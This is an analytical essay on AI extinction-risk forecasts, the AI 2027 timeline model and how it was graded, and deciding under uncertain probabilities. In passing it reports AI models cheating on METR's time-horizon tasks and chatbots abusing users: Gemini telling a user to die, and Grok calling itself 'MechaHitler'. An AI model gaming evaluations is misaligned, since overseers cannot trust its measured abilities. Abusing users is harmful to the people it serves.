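Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom must justify itself to those who lose out, whereas a company or a private donor can act on a hunch. If a government banned the open release of AI models, for instance, it would have to explain the ban to everyone who benefits from open models, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not explain it. They see three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound, and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

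One way to estimate the risk is to count similar past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these cases provide no evidence on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They accept that AI differs from elections or wars only in degree, but think the difference is very large.

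A tested theory can take the place of a count of past events, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

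Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on elections is no more relevant to predicting extinction from AI than to predicting a landing by aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. The tournament's figures are consistent with this suspicion, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. But people may also go to the meetups because they already find the arguments for danger convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine reasons why estimates might be too low, because in their view the people who use high estimates to justify restrictions have to defend those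 estimates.

One of their arguments for an upward bias seems mistaken. They say that a forecaster with a wide range should rationally report its higher end, because under the logarithmic score the penalty is infinite for giving 0% to something that happens. But the correct rule, which they give in a footnote, is to report the mean, even when it is far above the median, as it was in the town with the careless electrician.

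Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they say better evidence could in theory make forecasts of extinction useful. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, if the questions are well defined, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They praise the tournament for publishing the reasoning behind its forecasts, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average.

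### Whether anyone could detect an exaggerated risk

To support their point about records, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

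The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Their totals depend mostly on which of them happened to get more predictable events and fewer surprises, and that luck hides a tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the luck cancels out. They give identical answers, and so get identical scores, on 99% of the questions.

They differ only when the true probability *p* is below G's floor, *e*. If the event doesn't happen, F's score is better by about *e* − *p*. If it does happen, F's score is worse, and the difference is ln(*p*/*e*), a negative number. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives F an average advantage of about

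*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*

Integrating this from *p* = 0 to *p* = *e* gives its average over all the questions. The first term contributes −*e*²/4 and the rest contributes *e*²/2, so F's mean advantage per question is *e*²/4. Nearly all the variance comes from the few unlikely events that do happen. Integrating *p*(ln(*p*/*e*))² over the same range gives a variance of about *e*²/4 as well.

With a floor of 1%, F's expected lead after *N* questions is 0.000025*N*, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that number. If the lead follows a bell curve, F is ahead 95% of the time once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations. That requires 0.000025*N* = 1.645², or about 2.7, so *N* is about 108,000. The Brier score also needs on the order of 100,000 questions, instead of a trillion.

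Only about 1,080 of those questions have a true probability below 1%, and the others contribute nothing, so a tournament made up entirely of such unlikely events would need only about 1,080 questions. Using the bell curve makes these estimates a little too low, because a handful of surprises dominates the result. The exact figures are nearer 140,000 and 1,400. A simple count would also reveal the fault, because G would say 1% about 1,080 times, and only about five of those events would happen instead of the expected 11 or so.

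Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who gives extinction by AI a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. About 300 comparable, independent events would be enough to cast serious doubt on the 1% if none of them happened. A forecasting site could find out which of its users exaggerate by asking them a few hundred questions, such as whether a particular bank that looks sound will fail within a month.

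However, no one can collect 300 independent events that resemble extinction by AI, and no one would survive an extinction to score the forecasts. A forecaster's record on bank failures would help only if skill carried over from banks to AI. The tournament offers a little discouraging evidence on whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved, reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can yet detect such exaggeration in forecasts of extinction, though they are wrong that nobody can detect it at all.

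In the same results, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions. This weakens the paper's advice that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer those of the superforecasters. That advice was based on earlier research, which found that trained forecasters beat experts in the subject.

### Hickman's reply and the cost of having no number

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and then joined the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon after their essay appeared. She pointed out that they also make forecasts. They describe policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Hickman asked how much it would increase. Without a number, readers can't tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

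She also thinks numbers show why people disagree, because how much an event changes each person's estimate reveals how they see the world. Suppose you put existential risk from AI at about one in a million and she puts it at 10%. If a cyberattack used AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, your figure might rise to one in a thousand and hers only to 10.2%, because you had given such an attack a 1% chance and she had given it 80%.

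Her example is inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, must put the risk today at no less than 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she uses. This helps her case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had written "tiny" and "small". But it also hurts her case, because if a professional forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten in an illustration, very small probabilities from people with less practice deserve little trust.

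Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman considers this an advantage, because changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. As this example shows, a changing forecast can be useful when evidence arrives weekly and the outcome is known within months. But if the median forecast for extinction by AI rises from 5% to 10%, no comparable event will show whether the forecasters were responding to a change in the danger or to the news.

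Hickman also concedes that, for policymakers, much of the value of these exercises comes from identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, and that the details of the distribution of p(doom) matter less. Her point is a reason to hold tournaments and read the arguments, but not to quote the 0.38% estimate.

AI Impacts defends its surveys on similarly modest grounds. Grace says the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. She also says that any policy involves a guess about the future, and she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. But she calls the figures rough estimates, which should prompt more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. Someone who only wants to know what researchers favour can ask them directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over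 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it only determines who has to make the argument and doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the risk.

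Another reader argued that a government can't learn from even an accurate p(doom) how much a policy would change the risk, because the estimate combines the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. If astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, and a forecaster who was sure they would succeed might put the chance of extinction at nearly zero. If a government cancelled the mission because of that forecast, the forecast would be wrong. Forecasters can leave out the response to asteroids by estimating how often they strike, but this is much harder with AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

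Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that the risk was low because governments would regulate AI successfully. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how dangerous the technology is but give very different numbers because they expect different policies. Someone may then use the lower number to oppose the policies it assumes. Organisers could avoid this by asking for one forecast that assumes a particular policy and another that assumes its absence, but the tournament did not ask for any conditional forecasts of extinction from AI.

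## How AI forecasts that could be checked have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many of the people who make such forecasts also predict how fast AI will improve. The dates for some of those predictions have now passed.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI goes from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The forecasters said they had made it as concrete and quantitative as they could because most claims about the future are too vague. They knew this meant describing one future out of many. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year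 and still think AGI will probably arrive after it. In November 2025 they added a note about this to prevent misunderstandings.

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* explains the simulation behind the dates, which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the simulation extends the trend in AI systems' "time horizons", as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. METR also publishes a stricter figure for 80% success. The other version estimates when AI systems will reach the top score on a test of AI research skills, then adds time for the gaps between that test and real work.

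If growth is exponential, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

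The table shows how many months an AI system would need, on these assumptions, to reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours).

| Horizon at the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 1 second | 96 | 43 |
| 1 microsecond | 196 | 49 |

On the superexponential curve, a system that started out able to do only a microsecond of work would reach the target a year and a half later than one that started at 15 minutes.

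titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected both that the authors had not justified this curve and that the model's dates barely responded to inputs that ought to matter. The second fault is easy to mistake for a strength. An analyst who ran the simulation many times with different starting horizons would get reassuringly similar dates, but only because the formula forces them together. GiveWell's deworming model had a similar weakness, since no change to its inputs could reveal that the gain in income might fade.

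Others who looked at the code also distrusted the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in its trial of the simulation. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* was more sympathetic to the forecasters and argued that in several places titotal demanded too close a fit to past data.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism. It agreed that a graph it had posted on social media did not closely match the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, and it dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It still thought the model was the least bad one available. That is a reasonable defence of using a model to think with, but it doesn't justify trusting the spread of the model's results. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, did not trust that spread.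 The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

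### How the authors graded themselves

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Some of the predictions were easy to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
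| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The software score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Overall, the group judged that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a good result for a detailed scenario about a fast-moving field, and much better than critics who called it science fiction would have expected.

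The 65% is a rough number. The group's preferred ways of averaging gave between 58% and 66%, but taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected the higher figures because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less important. That is a sensible reason, but the choice affects the forecast date. In the scenario, AI begins to improve itself rapidly at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Those 21 months would become 36 at 58% of the scenario's pace, moving the date to April 2028, or 25 at 84%, moving it to May 2027.

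The 80% time horizon for coding grew either roughly on schedule or about a third slower than forecast, depending on which version of the forecast is checked. To grade the forecast, the group used a typical run from among those in which the original model produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. The real horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of that run, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

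In July 2026 the group added a note that the pace was "more like 75%", and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may have come from leaving older predictions out of the August assessment, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest. The update also acknowledged that some predictions had clearly failed. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed no sign that the American public cared more about AI than before.

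### Forecasters who expected too little

Other forecasters were wrong in the opposite direction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities participants gave to four results in AI.

| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
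| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 times. With the experts' probabilities, it would be about once in 500. But the results were not independent. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve explains all four, so they are closer to one bad miss than to four. Still, despite their excellent records on geopolitics, the superforecasters claimed more confidence than the evidence allowed when they gave 2.3% to something that happened three years later.

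The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, but the true figure was 10,000. Across the resolved questions, individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

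The institute has since reported that the median expert on a later panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were too high, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In a survey cited by the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best system reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Moving every AI forecast earlier, or every one later, would have made some of these forecasts less accurate.

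An older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" model, failed because of one input. The model estimated when companies would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says that Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one. Her figure came mainly from a single paper, which had measured progress on an easy task. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this input, but the range she allowed for it was still too narrow.

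Forecasts on Metaculus, where thousands of people predict and revise their answers, show how unstable AI dates can be. In 2020 its forecasters expected the first general AI system in about fifty years, and by early 2025 in about five. In July 2026 their median was October 2032, and for a weaker kind of general AI it was 23 August 2028. Nobody there believes that date is accurate to the day, which is only where the median fell, but a reader who sees only the headline figure can't tell that it could easily move by years.

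Forecasts in words were harder to grade than forecasts in numbers. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human as mostly false, but adds that the unevenness of AI's abilities makes it difficult to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. McLau may have been more wrong than Musk, but because he gave a number, his error can be measured, with a Brier score of 0.36.

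### Eleven hours or 270

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would be hard to confirm, because the measurement is less exact than it looks. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR called none of these figures robust.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities was rising by 15 points a year, and five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. Quoting "71 hours" without the other two figures is falsely precise, even though the number comes from a real test, and so is grading a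 forecast against it to within a few per cent.

The benchmark's tasks may also be unlike real work. In November 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He found that the systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, and he found the original AI 2027 curve to be more than 100 times too high.

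Differences in the tasks and how they are timed explain part of the gap. METR times tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Company staff also give AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, for which Naam tried to adjust. He acknowledges that the forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. If real-world horizons also doubled every four months, a hundredfold gap would delay the forecast by little more than two years. Naam's claim that they grow more slowly than this is more damaging to the forecast. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. These data cover only four months at one company, but they measure real work, which is closer to what the forecasts are about.

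### The reversal of November 2026

While Naam was arguing that progress was slower than forecast, the AI Futures Project concluded that it was faster. Its evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

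METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

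Readers can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to rely on conclusions without seeing the evidence, as did the people who cited the $3.41 figure for deworming without seeing the spreadsheet.

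Anthropic's August report shows how a threshold can make a tiny difference look important. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's indicators. The public statement was literally true of that estimate, but in the private version Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

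In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

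The forecast in the August update was more confident than its evidence justified. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was struck that three methods agreed on when coding would be automated, so he narrowed his forecast slightly. He called the methods independent, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors conceded in a footnote that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

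Kokotajlo's favourite method was also very sensitive to one of those guesses, how much AI was already speeding up programmers. He assumed that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when they were 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If programmers were already working at four times normal speed, as Anthropic's staff said in a survey, it would take 13 months. At 1.04 times normal speed, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months.

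The November forecast has its own weaknesses. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6, and the lower end would have been much less surprising. Yet one of the group's new results assumes a speed-up of exactly 1.7 and gives a median of February 2027. The group's simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group was right to move its dates earlier but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He questioned whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, since small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date a long way.

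Kokotajlo had already pushed his forecast back a long way by November 2025, when Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declared that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Marcus, who gave no range, claimed more certainty than the people he was criticising. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but dates that shift by more than a year within a few months can't support plans that depend on the exact year.

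### From speed to danger

The record of forecasts about the speed of AI progress bears on only part of the case for catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that dangerous kinds of AI system would become possible and affordable by 2070. If recent progress convinced him that this was certain, and he changed nothing else, his estimate of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. The rest of the case depends on whether companies can make such systems safe and whether people could stop one that wasn't. Faster progress might well make both harder, since it leaves less time for research, but benchmark scores don't measure how much harder.

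The tournament results support the same conclusion, since accuracy on the resolved questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. If he has, that would count against the superforecasters' views on timing, but it would not show that their 0.38% for extinction was too low, because a person can expect AGI soon and also expect it to be safe.

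The same gap affects the case that Lifland and his co-authors now make for an industry pause. They expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and they think companies are not on track to make such a system share human goals. Events will test the first claim within about a year. Their grading of the scenario gives little support to the second, although the scenario did include a few predictions about how AI systems would behave. One was that 2025 would bring no unprompted incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had encouraged some of this behavior but not all of it, and the authors could not decide whether to mark their prediction wrong.

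## Deciding when no single probability can be trusted

Funders and governments have to act on AI before anyone knows whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is closer to the true risk of extinction. But many of their decisions would be the same at either figure.

### The break-even test

A precaution is worth buying on expected value if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the amount of loss it would prevent. The break-even probability is therefore the cost divided by the loss prevented. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $1 billion loss, the break-even probability is 0.1%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% should both buy it. If the same precaution costs $10 million, the break-even probability rises to 1%, and only the person who puts the risk at 3% should buy it.

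A programme to prevent extinction would remove only some of the risk, so the calculation has to include the share it would remove. Suppose a funder is considering a $1 billion programme and could otherwise use the money to save lives at $5,000 each. At that rate, saving eight billion lives would be worth $40 trillion to the funder.

| Share of the risk the programme removes | Break-even risk | Funder who believes 0.38% | Funder who believes 3% |
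|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 0.1% | Pays | Pays |
| 1 in 400 | 1% | Refuses | Pays |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10% | Refuses | Refuses |

The two funders reach different decisions only if the programme removes about 1 part in 400. If it removes 1 in 40, the 3% estimate would have to be 30 times too high before the decision changed, so a better forecast is hardly worth paying for. Learning how effective the programme is could matter much more, because that can move the break-even point past both estimates.

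The test is less useful for deciding how much to spend. If each doubling of a budget removes the same additional share of the risk, the best budget is proportional to the probability. The funder who estimates 3% should then spend about eight times as much as the funder who estimates 0.38%, even if both estimates are well above break-even.

People who quote a probability without a threshold for action reveal little about what they would do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Her view bewildered experts. A risk of 15% is above every break-even point in the table.

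### Using a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, a belief should be represented by a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of one number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects this view but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the possibilities have no obvious symmetry. An answer of 54% seems arbitrary, while "somewhere between 10% and 80%" seems about right.

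The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, argued for such ranges in 2005. He held that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should keep every assignment of probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. On this view, even someone with unlimited computing power would have no reason to prefer 54% to 55% if their only evidence were the same three objects. Another philosopher, Mark Kaplan, called the demand for a single number "the sin of false precision".

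Joyce's approach distinguishes between cases that Scott Alexander would describe with the same 50%. A fair coin gets exactly 50%, because the evidence supports that figure, while a process you know nothing about gets a wide range of probabilities.

If every probability in the range is on the same side of break-even, the best choice is the same for all of them. When break-even is 0.1%, someone whose range runs from 0.38% to 3% should pay. When break-even is 1%, paying is better at some probabilities in the range and refusing is better at others, so the person needs a further rule. Elga argued that no acceptable rule exists.

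### Elga's two bets

Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one after the other. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you will learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about the money.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

If your probability of rain is a single number, you will accept Bet A when it is below 60% and Bet B when it is above 40%, so you will always accept at least one. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. It then seems reasonable to refuse either one. If you refuse both, however, you give up a guaranteed $5, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

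He considered several ways to avoid the problem. One is to bet as though your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. You would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste, but this is as arbitrary as believing 45% in the first place. The philosopher Sarah Moss later showed him a worse problem with the rule, which is that midpoints need not behave like probabilities. If three candidates in an election each have a range from 10% to 80%, you would pay $45 for a $100 ticket on each of them. You would spend $135 on tickets that can return at most $100, because only one candidate can win.

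You could also say that refusing Bet A commits you to accepting Bet B. Perhaps the refusal narrows your range to 60% to 80%, but then your belief about the weather has changed without any new evidence. Or perhaps you refuse Bet A with a plan to accept Bet B, and then stick to the plan. Elga replies that Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered you Bet A, so if you care only about money, your earlier refusal can't give you a reason to accept Bet B.

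In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in reply that Elga assumes too much about rational choice, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also defends probability ranges against Elga and notes that theories that use a single probability have serious trouble representing someone who has no opinion.

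Elga himself conceded an important exception in Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The exception is a worst-case rule, under which you choose the option whose lowest expected value across your range of probabilities is highest. If you have accepted Bet A, you will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee you $5. If you have refused Bet A, you will refuse Bet B too, because its worst expected value is a loss of $7.50, and you will end up with nothing. If you look ahead, you will accept Bet A because you can see that accepting it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing.

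Oddly, the rule can make you pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose a fair coin will win you $15 on heads and lose you $10 on tails. You want the bet because its expected value is $2.50. A friend who knows how the coin will land and whether it will rain offers to tell you whether the two match, meaning heads with rain or tails without. If they match, heads is as likely as rain, so its probability runs from 10% to 80%. If they don't match, it runs from 20% to 90%. Either answer makes the worst expected value negative, so you would turn down the bet. You would therefore pay your friend up to $2.50 not to tell you.

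Most funders will never face a matched pair of bets, but they do reject proposals one at a time that might be worth accepting together. A foundation might reject one project because it helps only if AI progress is fast, then reject another because it helps only if progress is slow. Judging the two together would show whether they offer a good return either way, and doing so is sensible whether or not perfectly rational people have ranges of probabilities.

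### One number and how far it might move

A forecaster can also give a single probability while admitting that the evidence for it is weak. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) argues that someone whose best guess is 37% should state that number along with its resilience, meaning how little they would expect it to change with more evidence. He argues that saying "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" instead throws information away. The forecaster might add, for example, that another hour's thought could double or halve the estimate.

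If you give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town you have never heard of, a few seconds on the internet would move your estimate almost to 0% or 100%. Nothing you can easily find out would move your 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads nearly as far.

An estimate's resilience affects whether to look for more evidence before acting. Lewis imagines someone who guesses that the United Nations has a 12% chance of declaring a famine in South Sudan this year, and who expects another five hours of work to move the guess by about 6 percentage points. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million to avert $100 million of harm if there is a famine, which breaks even at a 10% chance of famine. At 12%, acting at once has an expected gain of $2 million. If further work were equally likely to move the estimate to 18% or 6%, the funder could act only at 18%, where the expected gain is $8 million.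 That averages $4 million across the two cases, so the research is worth up to $2 million. If the work would move the estimate only to 11% or 13%, the funder would act either way and the research would be worth nothing.

Rounding the 12% to 10% would put the estimate at break-even and hide the reason to act. In a longer calculation, the one-sixth error would also carry through every later step.

Readers tend to take extra digits as a sign of expertise, as the experiments with exact and round prices suggested. If journalists repeat the 12% but drop the sentence about resilience, they remove the part that prevents false precision.

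A resilient estimate is also not necessarily well founded. An estimate can remain unchanged because the evidence is strong, or because no available evidence bears on it. Many participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk could truthfully have called their estimates resilient, since few of them changed their minds.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two. A funder who follows expected value and has to make a single decision immediately will make the same choice whether a 3% estimate is shaky or solid. The difference matters when the funder can wait, can reverse the decision later, or has to justify it to people who disagree.

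### Plans that hold up across a range

In robust decision making, a method developed largely at the RAND Corporation, analysts start with the available plans instead of a forecast. They test each plan in many imagined futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it so that it fails in fewer of them.

Suppose, for example, that a disaster would cost $1,000 billion. Moderate precautions cost $2 billion and reduce its probability by 60%, while strict ones cost $20 billion and reduce it by 90%. The table shows the expected total cost, including precautions, in billions of dollars for three possible levels of risk.

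| Plan | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Moderate precautions | 2.4 | 6 | 42 |
| Strict precautions | 20.1 | 21 | 30 |

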